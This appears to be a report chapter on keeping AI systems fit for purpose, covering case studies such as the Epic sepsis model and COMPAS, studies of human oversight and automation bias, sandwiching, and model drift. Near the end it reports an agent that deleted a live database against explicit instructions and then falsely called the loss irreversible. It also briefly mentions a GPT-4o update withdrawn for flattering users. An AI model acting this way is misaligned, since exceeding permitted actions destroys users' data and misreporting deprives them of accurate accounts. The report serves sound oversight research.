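Hospitals using the sepsis model still had to make local decisions. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alarm had to sound at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of cases. At the 60% setting, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the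 researchers had to leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

Even the better label depends partly on what doctors do. The study counted an infection only if someone had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so it missed patients whose sepsis nobody treated. Staff also saw the alerts, which may have prompted some of those tests and treatments and made the model look more accurate. Nobody yet knows whether the new version saves lives. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

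### A corrections tool at sentencing

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes COMPAS, a score sold by the US company Northpointe, as a way to gauge how likely a prisoner is to reoffend after release. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered whether a judge may use it in sentencing. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison term from a trial judge who referred to the COMPAS scores in Loomis's presentence report.

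The court noted that Northpointe had developed COMPAS to help the Department of Corrections decide on treatment, supervision and parole, not for use in sentencing. It upheld the sentence anyway. It allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required presentence reports that contain the scores to carry written warnings, including one that the tool was not developed for sentencing.

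The purpose got lost at a different point here than in the two hospital cases. Even a perfect prediction of reoffending would give a judge only part of what she needs, because a sentence also depends on how serious the crime was. The same prediction may be most of what an official needs to decide who gets a place on a treatment programme. Wisconsin's remedy was to warn the operator, in this case the judge, but she still cannot check how the score weighs a defendant's answers because Northpointe treats the method as a trade secret.

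A new use also changes which errors are tolerable. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of White defendants. Northpointe replied that its scores were calibrated. As Loftus and colleagues explain, the two sides were using different definitions of fairness. With Y for what the person actually does, Ŷ for the prediction, and a and a′ for two groups A, the definitions are:

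- Equalised odds: P(Ŷ = y | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′, Y = y). People who behave the same way get the correct prediction equally often in both groups.
- Calibration: P(Y = y | A = a, Ŷ = y) = P(Y = y | A = a′, Ŷ = y). A given prediction is correct equally often in both groups.

When the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool cannot satisfy both except in special cases, such as when it makes no errors. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another, and a "high risk" label catches 60% of reoffenders and is right 60% of the time in both groups. In the first group, the tool labels 30 reoffenders and 20 others, so it wrongly labels 40% of the people who don't reoffend. In the second, it labels 12 reoffenders and 8 others, so it wrongly labels only 10%.

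Whether that difference is acceptable depends on how the label is used. A false alarm that leads to an extra meeting with a supervision officer takes up an afternoon of the person's time, but one that adds to a prison term does far more harm. An error rate that is acceptable for supervision may therefore be too high for sentencing.

### Experts who do not report to the builders

Builders can try to recover the purpose by talking to people who know the work, but this sometimes fails even when everyone follows the usual advice. A four-year study of AI developers at a fashion company suggests why. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Vendraminelli, Narayanan and Karunakaran (2024) compared two projects by the same developers at a New York-based multinational they call Weave. The developers reported to the chief operating officer and had no power to make anyone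 in another department meet them.

The first project ran from May 2020 to May 2022 and concerned stock allocation. Each week Weave distributed about 5,000 products among roughly 180 North American stores, and some stores ended up with too much while others ran out. Ten employees called allocators made these decisions, and all reported to one manager. He told each of them by email to offer the developers time for interviews. The allocators cared about the project because allocation was the core of their job, and they described the work in much the same way. They all complained that the sales forecasts were poor, so they often overrode them.

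That gave the developers a problem they knew how to solve. They replaced the forecasting formula, a weighted moving average, with a neural network and left the allocators' screens unchanged. The new tool improved allocators' decisions in a trial in summer 2021, and every allocator had it by early 2022.

The second project, from July 2021 to December 2023, concerned store staffing. Executives wanted more sales for each dollar of payroll. The retail finance managers suspected that some store managers were bad at scheduling, so the developers set out to interview store managers. There were about 180 of them, under 36 district managers, and nobody could introduce the developers to all of them. They picked nine and reached five. On a visit to a Los Angeles store, they waited almost half an hour and then met only an assistant manager, because the store manager was busy changing the window display.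 She considered scheduling a side task.

The interviews also produced three incompatible ideas of a good schedule:

- Retail finance managers wanted payroll to stay below a set percentage of sales.
- District managers wanted staffing to match the number of customers coming through the door.
- Store managers wanted to give their most experienced staff a full 40 hours a week, to keep them motivated.

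An existing spreadsheet was supposed to enforce the finance managers' target. One store manager admitted to entering arbitrary numbers until it showed the right percentage. Another had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week when the spreadsheet allowed 1,814.

Under pressure to deliver something, the developers chose the finance managers' measure, mainly because those managers had been the most involved. They built a tool to adjust each store's payroll target, although they had already seen store managers ignore such targets. In a trial at twenty stores, the tool had no effect on revenue or costs. Weave scrapped it in November 2023 and began looking for a product to buy.

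Vendraminelli and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to how Weave had organised the two kinds of work. One group controlled allocation, treated it as its main task and did it consistently. Several groups had a say in scheduling, the store managers saw it as a minor task, and practice differed from store to store. The developers are unlikely to have lacked skill, since they used the same methods both times and had more experience the second time. However, the two projects were at one company and differed in several ways at once, so the study cannot show which difference mattered most.

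The researchers recommend giving developers some formal authority over experts' time, or appointing go-betweens with that authority, such as product managers. That would probably have got the developers into more stores, but they still would not have known which of the three schedules Weave wanted. That was an architect's decision, but the executives had left it to the builders, who settled it by choosing the most helpful department. An outside vendor would have the same problem and know even less about the stores.

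Success harmed the experts who had been generous with their time. By December 2023, Weave employed about half as many allocators as before. The next experts the developers approach may have heard about this. Weave also now has fewer people who would recognise a bad forecast.

### Advisers, evaluators and designers

An organisation that involves its experts still has to decide how much power to give them. An expert who serves as an adviser answers questions and comments on the product, but someone else decides what to do with her advice. As an evaluator, she writes the criteria the team uses to judge the system, so the engineers have to work towards her idea of quality. As a designer, she can change the product herself.

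In the talk *How to Leverage Domain Expertise*, Lovejoy (2026), a doctor who moved into AI companies, recommends making one domain expert accountable for the quality of the AI's output, with the authority to decide. He describes an unnamed company where two senior clinicians had a largely advisory role. Nobody was clear about who had the final word, and work to improve quality was slow. Both clinicians left after 12 to 18 months, taking what they had learned about the product with them.

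Lovejoy names three roles for domain experts. The "Oracle" inspects outputs and fixes the product directly, often by rewriting the prompts that instruct a language model. The "Evaluator" sets up measurements and leaves most fixes to engineers. The "Architect" designs a system that assesses and improves the product largely by itself. That job is much narrower than deciding what the product is for, and in this report's terms, his Architect is a builder with domain expertise.

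Which role fits depends mostly on whether a team can measure quality. At Granola, which makes software for meeting notes, a writer who joined as the first employee wrote all the prompts, because there is no objectively perfect meeting note. Tandem, which turns doctors' consultations into notes, began the same way with one doctor. When he could no longer cover every specialty and country, the company gave other doctors their own parts of the product to adjust. Anterior's software checks requests for scans and treatments on behalf of US insurers, and either approves them or passes them to a clinician. Reviewers can compare those decisions with medical evidence, so Anterior hired clinicians to assess outputs and gave engineers the results.

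Lovejoy worked at both Tandem and Anterior and gives no figures on whether these arrangements improved their products, so his examples show only that the arrangements are workable. He is more persuasive on choosing the right expert. A medical degree does not qualify someone to shape a product for medical coding (translating treatments into billing codes), so the company needs someone who has done that coding.

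When experts have direct control, nobody else may check their changes, which is also the risk of letting a doctor write her own software. Written criteria are slower, but other people can read them and disagree with them.

Criteria also take more than one attempt to write. Yan, Bischof and colleagues (2024), in *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part II)*, report that people change their minds about what counts as a good output as they see more of them. They advise teams to look at real inputs and outputs every day and update the criteria. They also saw many teams buy ready-made tests for qualities such as tone or conciseness without considering how a system might fail in their field. Tests for tone and conciseness would not catch a wrong dose in a discharge letter, for example.

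### HealthBench and what its criteria miss

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a large example of experts as evaluators. It contains 5,000 conversations about health between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria for judging the model's next reply. The 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries, wrote 48,562 criteria in total. Meeting a criterion adds or subtracts points, so a reply might gain points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and lose points for recommending an unsafe drug. Another language model checks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the reply's total points divided by the maximum available.

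This puts medical judgment into the evaluation step, where the first Epic model had needed it. To score higher, a developer has to produce answers that physicians would approve of, not just answers that match an exam key. The criteria also show the physicians' judgment, so another doctor can read one and object to it.

But the criteria apply only to the text of a reply, not to what the patient did next. OpenAI created many of the conversations artificially, and real patients may leave out the symptom that matters or stop reading after the first line. One of HealthBench's themes is health care in different parts of the world, but no general set of criteria can cover local details such as a clinic's laboratory closing at weekends. A reply that recommends a same-day blood test might score well but be useless at that clinic on a Saturday.

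An average over thousands of conversations can also hide a few dangerous answers, and a hospital can't determine from it what score is good enough. A hospital that wants a model to answer patients' messages at night would have to set its own minimum score and list the mistakes that would rule a model out whatever its score. To do this, it needs someone who knows which patients write at night and how long they would wait for a nurse to call back.

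## What happens when operators cannot judge the output

Suppose the hospital sets its minimum score and has a nurse read each of the model's night-time replies before it goes to a patient. Some replies will be wrong, and her check protects patients only if she can tell which ones. A weak check can be worse than none because it can add more errors than it removes.

### When a check adds errors

To catch a mistake, an overseer has to notice a cue that something is wrong and interpret it correctly. If a sepsis alarm sounds for a patient who is sitting up and eating lunch, his appearance suggests the alarm may be wrong. The nurse has to look at him as well as the screen, and she has to know that some patients look well in the early hours of sepsis.

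Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks like this, measures how well she does with two rates. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that she catches. The false-alarm rate F is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. If a share p of all outputs is wrong to begin with, the share that is wrong after her check is

p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F

The first term is the errors she misses and the second is the correct outputs she spoils. Without her, the share would be p, so her check helps only if

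pH > (1 − p)F

Take an invented system that produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong.

| Who checks | H | F | Errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Expert | 0.8 | 0.02 | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| Novice | 0.4 | 0.05 | 30 | 47.5 | 77.5 |

The novice catches 20 errors but also overturns 5% of the correct outputs. Because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, even that small false-alarm rate introduces many new errors. At these rates, the novice's check helps only if more than about 11% of the outputs are wrong, and the expert's helps only if more than about 2.4% are. If the hospital bought a better system that was wrong only 2% of the time, the expert would do more harm than good unless she also became less willing to overturn its outputs.

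The calculation assumes that the overseer correctly repairs every error she catches. If the expert repaired only half of those she caught, 49 errors would remain and her work would be almost worthless. The calculation also assumes that H and F do not change with the error rate, and that her time costs nothing.

In medicine, the least realistic assumption is that missed errors and spoiled outputs do equal harm. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a spoiled output, the check helps when kpH > (1 − p)F, and the novice's check helps once k passes about 2.4. A needless call to a patient takes a few minutes, while a missed heart attack may be fatal, so a hospital could reasonably want even a poor check on its night-time messages.

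Telling the novice to be more careful may not help much. *Beyond Accuracy* is a study of language models that act as overseers, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sets out the distinction that explains why. Sensitivity, or d′, is how well an overseer distinguishes flawed work from sound work. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem she requires before she rejects something. In the standard version of the theory,

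d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The expert's d′ is about 2.9 and the novice's about 1.4. A warning can make the novice more suspicious, which changes her criterion but not her sensitivity. If she became suspicious enough to catch 80% of errors, as the expert does, she would also overturn about 29% of the correct outputs and leave roughly 287 errors. With the best possible criterion she would overturn almost nothing, and about 48 errors would remain. To do much better than that, she has to get better at telling right from wrong.

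### Automation bias and plain ignorance

Automation bias, or too much deference to a machine's output, leads to two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes them as errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A nurse makes an error of commission if she starts treatment because an alarm sounded, although the patient's chart shows a harmless reason for his fever. She makes an error of omission if she relies on a silent alarm and walks past a patient who is getting worse.

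Researchers often measure automation bias by asking people for an answer, showing them the machine's, and counting how often wrong advice makes them give up a right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, explains that this method separates the bias from other errors of thinking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, also counts switches to wrong advice, and acknowledges that this captures only errors of commission.

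The method also separates automation bias from ignorance. Someone who starts without the right answer cannot abandon it, so she would show little automation bias on this measure even if she always followed wrong advice. The two problems need different remedies. More time or a different screen might help a biased expert, who has the evidence but gives it too little weight. A novice may not understand the same evidence even after studying it for an hour.

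The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably.

AI agents may make this worse because they ask for permission so often. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also report that people take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Anyone can notice these signs, but a language model can produce both even when its answer is wrong.

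### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

A large trial shows that people without medical training can struggle to use a model that has more medical knowledge than they do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults scenarios describing medical problems they might face at home. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

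The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
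| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People in the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with a model. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action.

Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below what the models achieved alone. One reason is that users left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. For example, a patient with a headache may not think to mention a stiff neck, which a doctor would know is important.

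Users then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is less than five percentage points better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Two participants sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Neither saw the other's answer, and the first would have needed some medical knowledge to suspect that hers was wrong.

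A few users did better. One seems to have held back a symptom on purpose and later used it to test the model's suggestions, which takes no medical training. Others steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants also only imagined being ill. No group of doctors used the models, so the trial cannot show how much expertise would have helped. These limits matter less for its finding about testing. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, the results were better than with real people and only weakly related to theirs, so a builder who tested only with simulated patients would have missed most of the problem.

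### Workers outside their own occupation

Operators usually know more about their task than a member of the public does, and an experiment at IG, a UK financial technology company, suggests that the size of that gap matters. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked employees to plan and then write an article like those IG publishes on its website, and randomly gave some of them AI tools. Two of the researchers also worked on the fashion-company study.

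The 78 participants were 12 web analysts who write such articles as part of their job, 26 marketing specialists, and 40 technology specialists such as software developers and data scientists (Rand, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, 2026). The average grades below, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) and from Rand.

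| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, the marketing specialists and the technology specialists both planned as well as the web analysts. The marketing specialists also wrote nearly as well as the analysts, but the technology specialists scored about 3.4 in writing with or without AI.

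Some technology specialists made the AI's text worse. *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026; Bojinov worked on the study) reports that they cut what they saw as marketing spin, shortened articles below the best length for search engines and removed the lines that invite readers to act. These cuts are false alarms in the formula's sense, because people removed things the AI had got right when they didn't know why they were there. One data scientist admitted that he had added "random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing. Others made the opposite mistake. Harvard Business Review reports that many technologists simply copied and pasted the AI's suggestions.

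The two tasks may differ in that a plan follows a template, so an outsider can see whether anything is missing. An article depends on many small choices of tone and emphasis that are hard to write down. This explanation comes from interviews after the experiment, so it is less certain than the grades. The grades are also rough, because the experiment included only 12 web analysts, some with AI and some without.

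The result is more worrying for a manager because the time saved could hide it. Across all groups, writing took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without it, so a manager who measured only time would see a success in every department.

### Programmers and code that passes its tests

Both of these studies asked people to produce something with AI's help. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to testing oversight, because the researchers planted the errors and knew where they were. They had 36 programmers complete six short Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the visible checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had told participants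 that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Knowledge of the work, in this case skill in Python, was associated with better oversight. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, although using agents often is not the same as knowing how they fail.

The groups were small (6, 23 and 7 people), participants rated their own skill, and the beginners' figure is two defects out of twelve. Researchers cannot randomly assign expertise, so the advanced programmers may also differ in other ways, such as patience. Even the advanced group left more than four in ten defects in place.

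Participants usually did not know when they had missed a silent defect. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer that asked its reviewers to report any code they felt unsure about would have heard about few of these defects. Time was a better indicator than confidence, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

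Oversight failed at different points. Some people ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect. Others looked in the right area but did not produce evidence of it, and some had the evidence but misread it. More time might help the first two groups, but the third probably needs to know more.

An obvious failure made participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small. The tasks also varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. If the pattern holds, operators of reliable systems would probably miss many silent defects, because they see long runs of correct outputs between errors.

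### Experts follow wrong advice too

Specialists accepted wrong advice before today's language models existed. Susanne Gaube, later a lead author of the oversight framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, studied this with Suresh and colleagues in *Do as AI say* (2021). They showed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at X-rays but have less training in reading them. Every participant got six right suggestions and two wrong ones.

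| | Radiologists | Less specialised physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong | 27.54% | 41.73% |
| Rejected the wrong advice both times | 28.26% | 17.32% |

Expertise helped, but more than a quarter of the specialists still got both cases wrong. The radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower than advice labelled as human, but they were no less likely to be misled by it. Asking staff whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to measure how much they rely on it. Humans wrote all the advice, including the advice labelled as AI, so the study tested reactions to a label and not to real AI output. The physicians also took part online, with no patient at risk.

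Wrong AI suggestions seem to have a similar effect on radiologists reading mammograms. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites work by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions for BI-RADS, the standard scale for mammogram findings, made radiologists at every level of experience perform worse.

Experts may also spot an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct outputs. Overturning every output they disagreed with would have reduced errors only if more than about 18.5% of outputs were wrong. In practice, they rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, revising 21% when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

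An expert can also be closer to a novice than her job title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts over-rely on AI especially when a task is slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer has an agent write code in a language that is new to her. A hospital that lists "a physician" as the overseer of its sepsis alarm should therefore consider the physician's specialty. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that long use of AI can erode the skills needed for oversight.

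### Why child-welfare workers caught errors

People sometimes override a faulty system quite well. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool to help them decide which calls to investigate. The tool scored the risk to the children from 1 to 20 and marked the highest-risk cases as "mandatory" investigations, which staff could turn down only with a supervisor's approval.

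The system then miscalculated some scores, mostly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. Most of the scores shown were still correct or close to correct. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 referrals.

Overall, the workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. The difference is modest, and they still followed most of the mistaken labels.

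The workers did better when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases where the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. When social workers then visited the families, they offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others in that band. The recalculated score is only another prediction, but the results of the visits suggest that the workers had picked up on real risk and not merely guessed what the software should have shown.

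De-Arteaga and colleagues offer some reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call, had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and could open the county's records directly, which still held the correct information. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. A list of inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have led the workers not to look at the original records.

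A retrospective study cannot show which of these mattered most, but access to independent evidence is a plausible explanation. The call workers had information that did not come from the faulty calculation. The nurse at the bedside does too, because she can examine the patient. The nurse who reads the model's replies at night may have only the patient's message and the reply, so she has less to check the reply against, however good she is.

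### Explanations, briefings and confidence scores

An AI system's explanations may not make up for an overseer's lack of expertise. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research showing that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but that they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If a model warns that two drugs interact and links to the drug reference page that lists the interaction, a nurse can check it in a minute. If it highlights a supposed tumour on an X-ray, she can see where it is but still needs a radiologist to judge whether it is a tumour.

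*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested 117 less specialised physicians and 106 radiologists, and found that the less specialised group did better with correct, explained advice. That helps if the AI is usually right. But the physician is there to catch the AI's mistakes, and better results with correct advice do not show that less specialised physicians can spot them.

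Teaching people about the tool can also fail to help. MIT Sloan describes an experiment in which management consultants worked on a task the AI could not do well. Consultants with the AI performed 13 percentage points worse than those without it, and those who also received an overview of the tool performed 24 points worse. One of the researchers, Dell'Acqua, said that people would "kind of switch off their brains". The consultants' written justifications got better even when their recommendations were wrong, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. One short overview is weak evidence about proper training, but the result suggests that a briefing can raise confidence faster than skill.

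*Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. An expert can then compare her own judgment with the AI's. This helps a novice less, because her first answer may be a guess that she has no good reason to defend.

Confidence scores could also help people decide which outputs to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which shares only its main title with the study of AI overseers, uses signal detection theory to analyse how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It concludes that people can make better decisions with a less accurate AI than with a more accurate one if the less accurate AI's confidence scores are more informative.

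For example, suppose an expert has time to check 150 of 1,000 outputs. System A makes 50 errors and gives no sign of where they are, so she checks a random sample. The sample would contain about 7 errors. She would fix 6 of them and spoil about 3 correct outputs, leaving about 47 errors. System B makes 100 errors, but 80 of them are among 150 outputs that it marks as uncertain. If she checks those 150, she would fix 64 errors and spoil 1 or 2 correct outputs, leaving about 37 errors.

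The confidence scores help because they raise the error rate among the outputs that people check, which makes pH > (1 − p)F easier to satisfy. Even the novice's check now cuts system B's errors, from 100 to about 72, but that is still more than system A makes with no check. Both results also assume that people judge uncertain cases as accurately as the others, though uncertain cases are probably harder.

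Experts may need help deciding which outputs to check. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, domain experts overseeing an AI grader mostly began by grading all the students' tests themselves. Later they suggested focusing on the tests that mattered, such as those with unusual answers, zero or full marks, or a score low enough to fail the student. To choose well among these, they needed system expertise, which includes knowing where the AI tends to go wrong.

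### Non-experts supervising a stronger model

AI safety researchers test whether help of this kind is good enough with a method often called sandwiching. They choose a task for which a model has more knowledge than non-experts do, but on which experts can still tell good work from bad. The non-experts try to get correct results from the model without consulting the experts. They may use whatever aid the researchers want to test, such as explanations or criticism from a second model. The experts then grade the results.

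The aid succeeds only if the supervised results are better than what either the non-experts or the model could produce alone. Ideally, they come close to what experts would produce. Researchers are interested in this because models may one day do work that no human expert can grade, and by then it will be too late to find out whether the method works.

The medical trial by Bean and colleagues has most of the parts of a supervision test, though it was not designed as one. Members of the public used models with more medical knowledge than they had, and doctors set the standard. As supervision, the result was poor, since people with a model named a relevant condition much less often than the model alone. But the participants were looking for advice and had no special help in checking it. The trial therefore sets a baseline for a good aid to beat, and does not show that no aid can work.

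In the programming experiment, participants could question the agent about its code but still missed many silent defects. The same agent had written the defects and answered the questions. A second model might help participants find more defects, because it could point out errors that the first one missed.

However, someone still has to judge the second model's criticism. AI overseers may also have weaknesses. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether a language model relies too much on a security scanner's assurances, as people do on AI. *Beyond Accuracy*, the 2026 study, tests whether a longer record of the steps behind a recommendation makes an AI overseer reject more correct work.

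The most useful assistant for a less expert overseer is probably one that turns a hard judgment into something the overseer can check. If a second model flags that a reply to a patient lists ten times the usual dose, a nurse can look up the dose and stop the message. But if the two models give conflicting answers about whether the patient's kidneys can tolerate the drug, she needs to call a doctor.

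## Keeping a system fit for its purpose after delivery

A nurse who catches a model's dosing error protects one patient. If the error comes from a change someone made to the model's instructions last week, she will keep seeing it until someone finds the cause. Finding the cause is the technician's job, which starts when the builder's project ends and lasts as long as the system stays in use.

### The technician's loop

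The technician works in a repeating cycle of recording the system's versions and settings, monitoring it, diagnosing what has changed, making or requesting a correction, testing again and informing the operators. The renamed lactate test shows what each step requires.

To find what has changed in a system, a technician needs a record of how it was set up before. For the sepsis alarm, her record would contain the model version, the threshold and the laboratory codes that feed each input. A system built on a language model needs a longer record, including the instructions sent with every request, the documents the model can search and the tools it may use. If the software saves these details with each output, she can compare outputs from before and after a change.

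She can monitor inputs, outputs and outcomes. Missing lactate values show up in the inputs within a day, and the number of alarms, an output, may fall soon afterwards. The hospital learns the outcome, whether the alarm still catches sepsis, only after doctors have diagnosed the patients, so a hospital that monitored only outcomes could run a faulty alarm for weeks.

To diagnose the fault, she has to distinguish a broken feed from a quiet week and learn from the builder how heavily the model relies on lactate. The correction might be one line in a list of codes. She then reruns a set of saved cases, including some without a lactate result, because a repair in one place can break something in another. Finally, she tells the nurses that alarms will become more frequent when the feed returns, since a nurse who doesn't know why may take this for a new fault. She also tells them which patients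 the alarm scored without lactate, because some may still be on the ward.

### Changes in the data, the setting and the model

Drift, a change over time that makes a system less accurate, can start in the data, the setting or the model. Let x be a patient's record, y whether the patient has sepsis, and f the model that gives the risk score f(x). The data drift when the values of x change because the hospital sees different patients or records them differently. The setting drifts when the chance of sepsis for a given record, P(y | x), changes. The model changes when the vendor replaces f with f′. The table gives the usual case.

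| What changes | Example | Who can see it first | Why others may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The laboratory renames a test | Technician | The nurse notices only fewer alarms |
| Setting | A new clinic treats infections earlier, so fewer patients who look ill have sepsis | Operator, or the architect if she ordered the change | The data feed looks normal |
| Model | The vendor installs a new version | Builder | The product may keep its old name |

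A change in the conditions of use can do a lot of damage without showing on a dashboard. At a sepsis rate of 6.5%, the more sensitive of the two hypothetical alarm settings gave 52 true alarms and about 94 false ones per 1,000 patients. If the new clinic cuts the rate to 3%, the same setting gives 24 true alarms and 97 false ones. The share of alarms that are true falls from 36% to 20%, while the total falls only from about 146 to 121. The technician sees slightly fewer alarms that month and no fault in the software, while the nurse sees that four alarms in five are now false. The architect has to decide whether the old threshold still makes sense.

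The alarm can also distort the data when it works. If nurses act on it in time, some of the patients it flags will never meet the full criteria for sepsis, and those alarms will appear in the log as false. A technician who has the model retrained on that log could make it stop flagging similar patients.

### When the supplier replaces the model

In October 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT. People who had learned which requests it handled well and when to double-check its answers had to learn this again for another model. A supplier can also change a model without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering.

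A replacement model can have a higher average score and still be unsafe for a particular customer. Suppose a company has 200 saved requests with agreed answers. The old model gets 180 right and the new one gets 184. The new model may have fixed 16 of the old errors and introduced 12 new ones. Staff have learned to watch for the old errors but don't yet know to watch for the new ones.

A careful customer would therefore compare the two models case by case, and would also retest:

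- the standing instructions, which may contain workarounds for the old model's habits
- requests that the model should refuse or pass to a person
- the layout of its answers, if other software reads them
- its links to records and tools, including what it can alter or delete
- the staff's own checks, by planting a few errors of the new model's kind

A test that finds no dangerous errors only puts an upper limit on their likely rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n. A hospital that finds no dangerous replies in 100 test cases can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. At a 3% rate, a model that answers 200 patients a night would give an average of six dangerous replies each night. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence, the hospital would need about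 3,000 cases. Most small organisations don't have that many, so they would do better to limit what the new model may do at first and to keep a person checking its answers.

### The Replit deletion

When nobody holds the technician's role, a product may rely on safeguards that its user cannot put in place. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who is not an engineer, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-English requests. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin published screenshots on the social network X. The agent's messages described the deletion as irreversible, but he was able to restore the data himself.

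Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. The repairs he listed indicate what had been missing.

- *The user* had no technician. He had given his ban on changes as a written instruction, which locks nothing, and he had only the agent's word on whether the data could be restored.
- *The company* sold the service to people who cannot code, so it could not count on them to add the usual safeguards. Masad also acknowledged that the agent had not had access to the proper internal documentation, which may explain the wrong message about restoring data.
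- *The product* did not automatically keep the database for development apart from the live one. It also had no mode in which the agent could discuss a plan without being able to carry it out.

A technician would probably have separated the two databases, limited the agent's permissions and practised restoring data before anyone needed to. These precautions are routine in software companies, and none requires understanding why the agent acted as it did. The public account comes from the two men's posts, and neither man explains the agent's behaviour.

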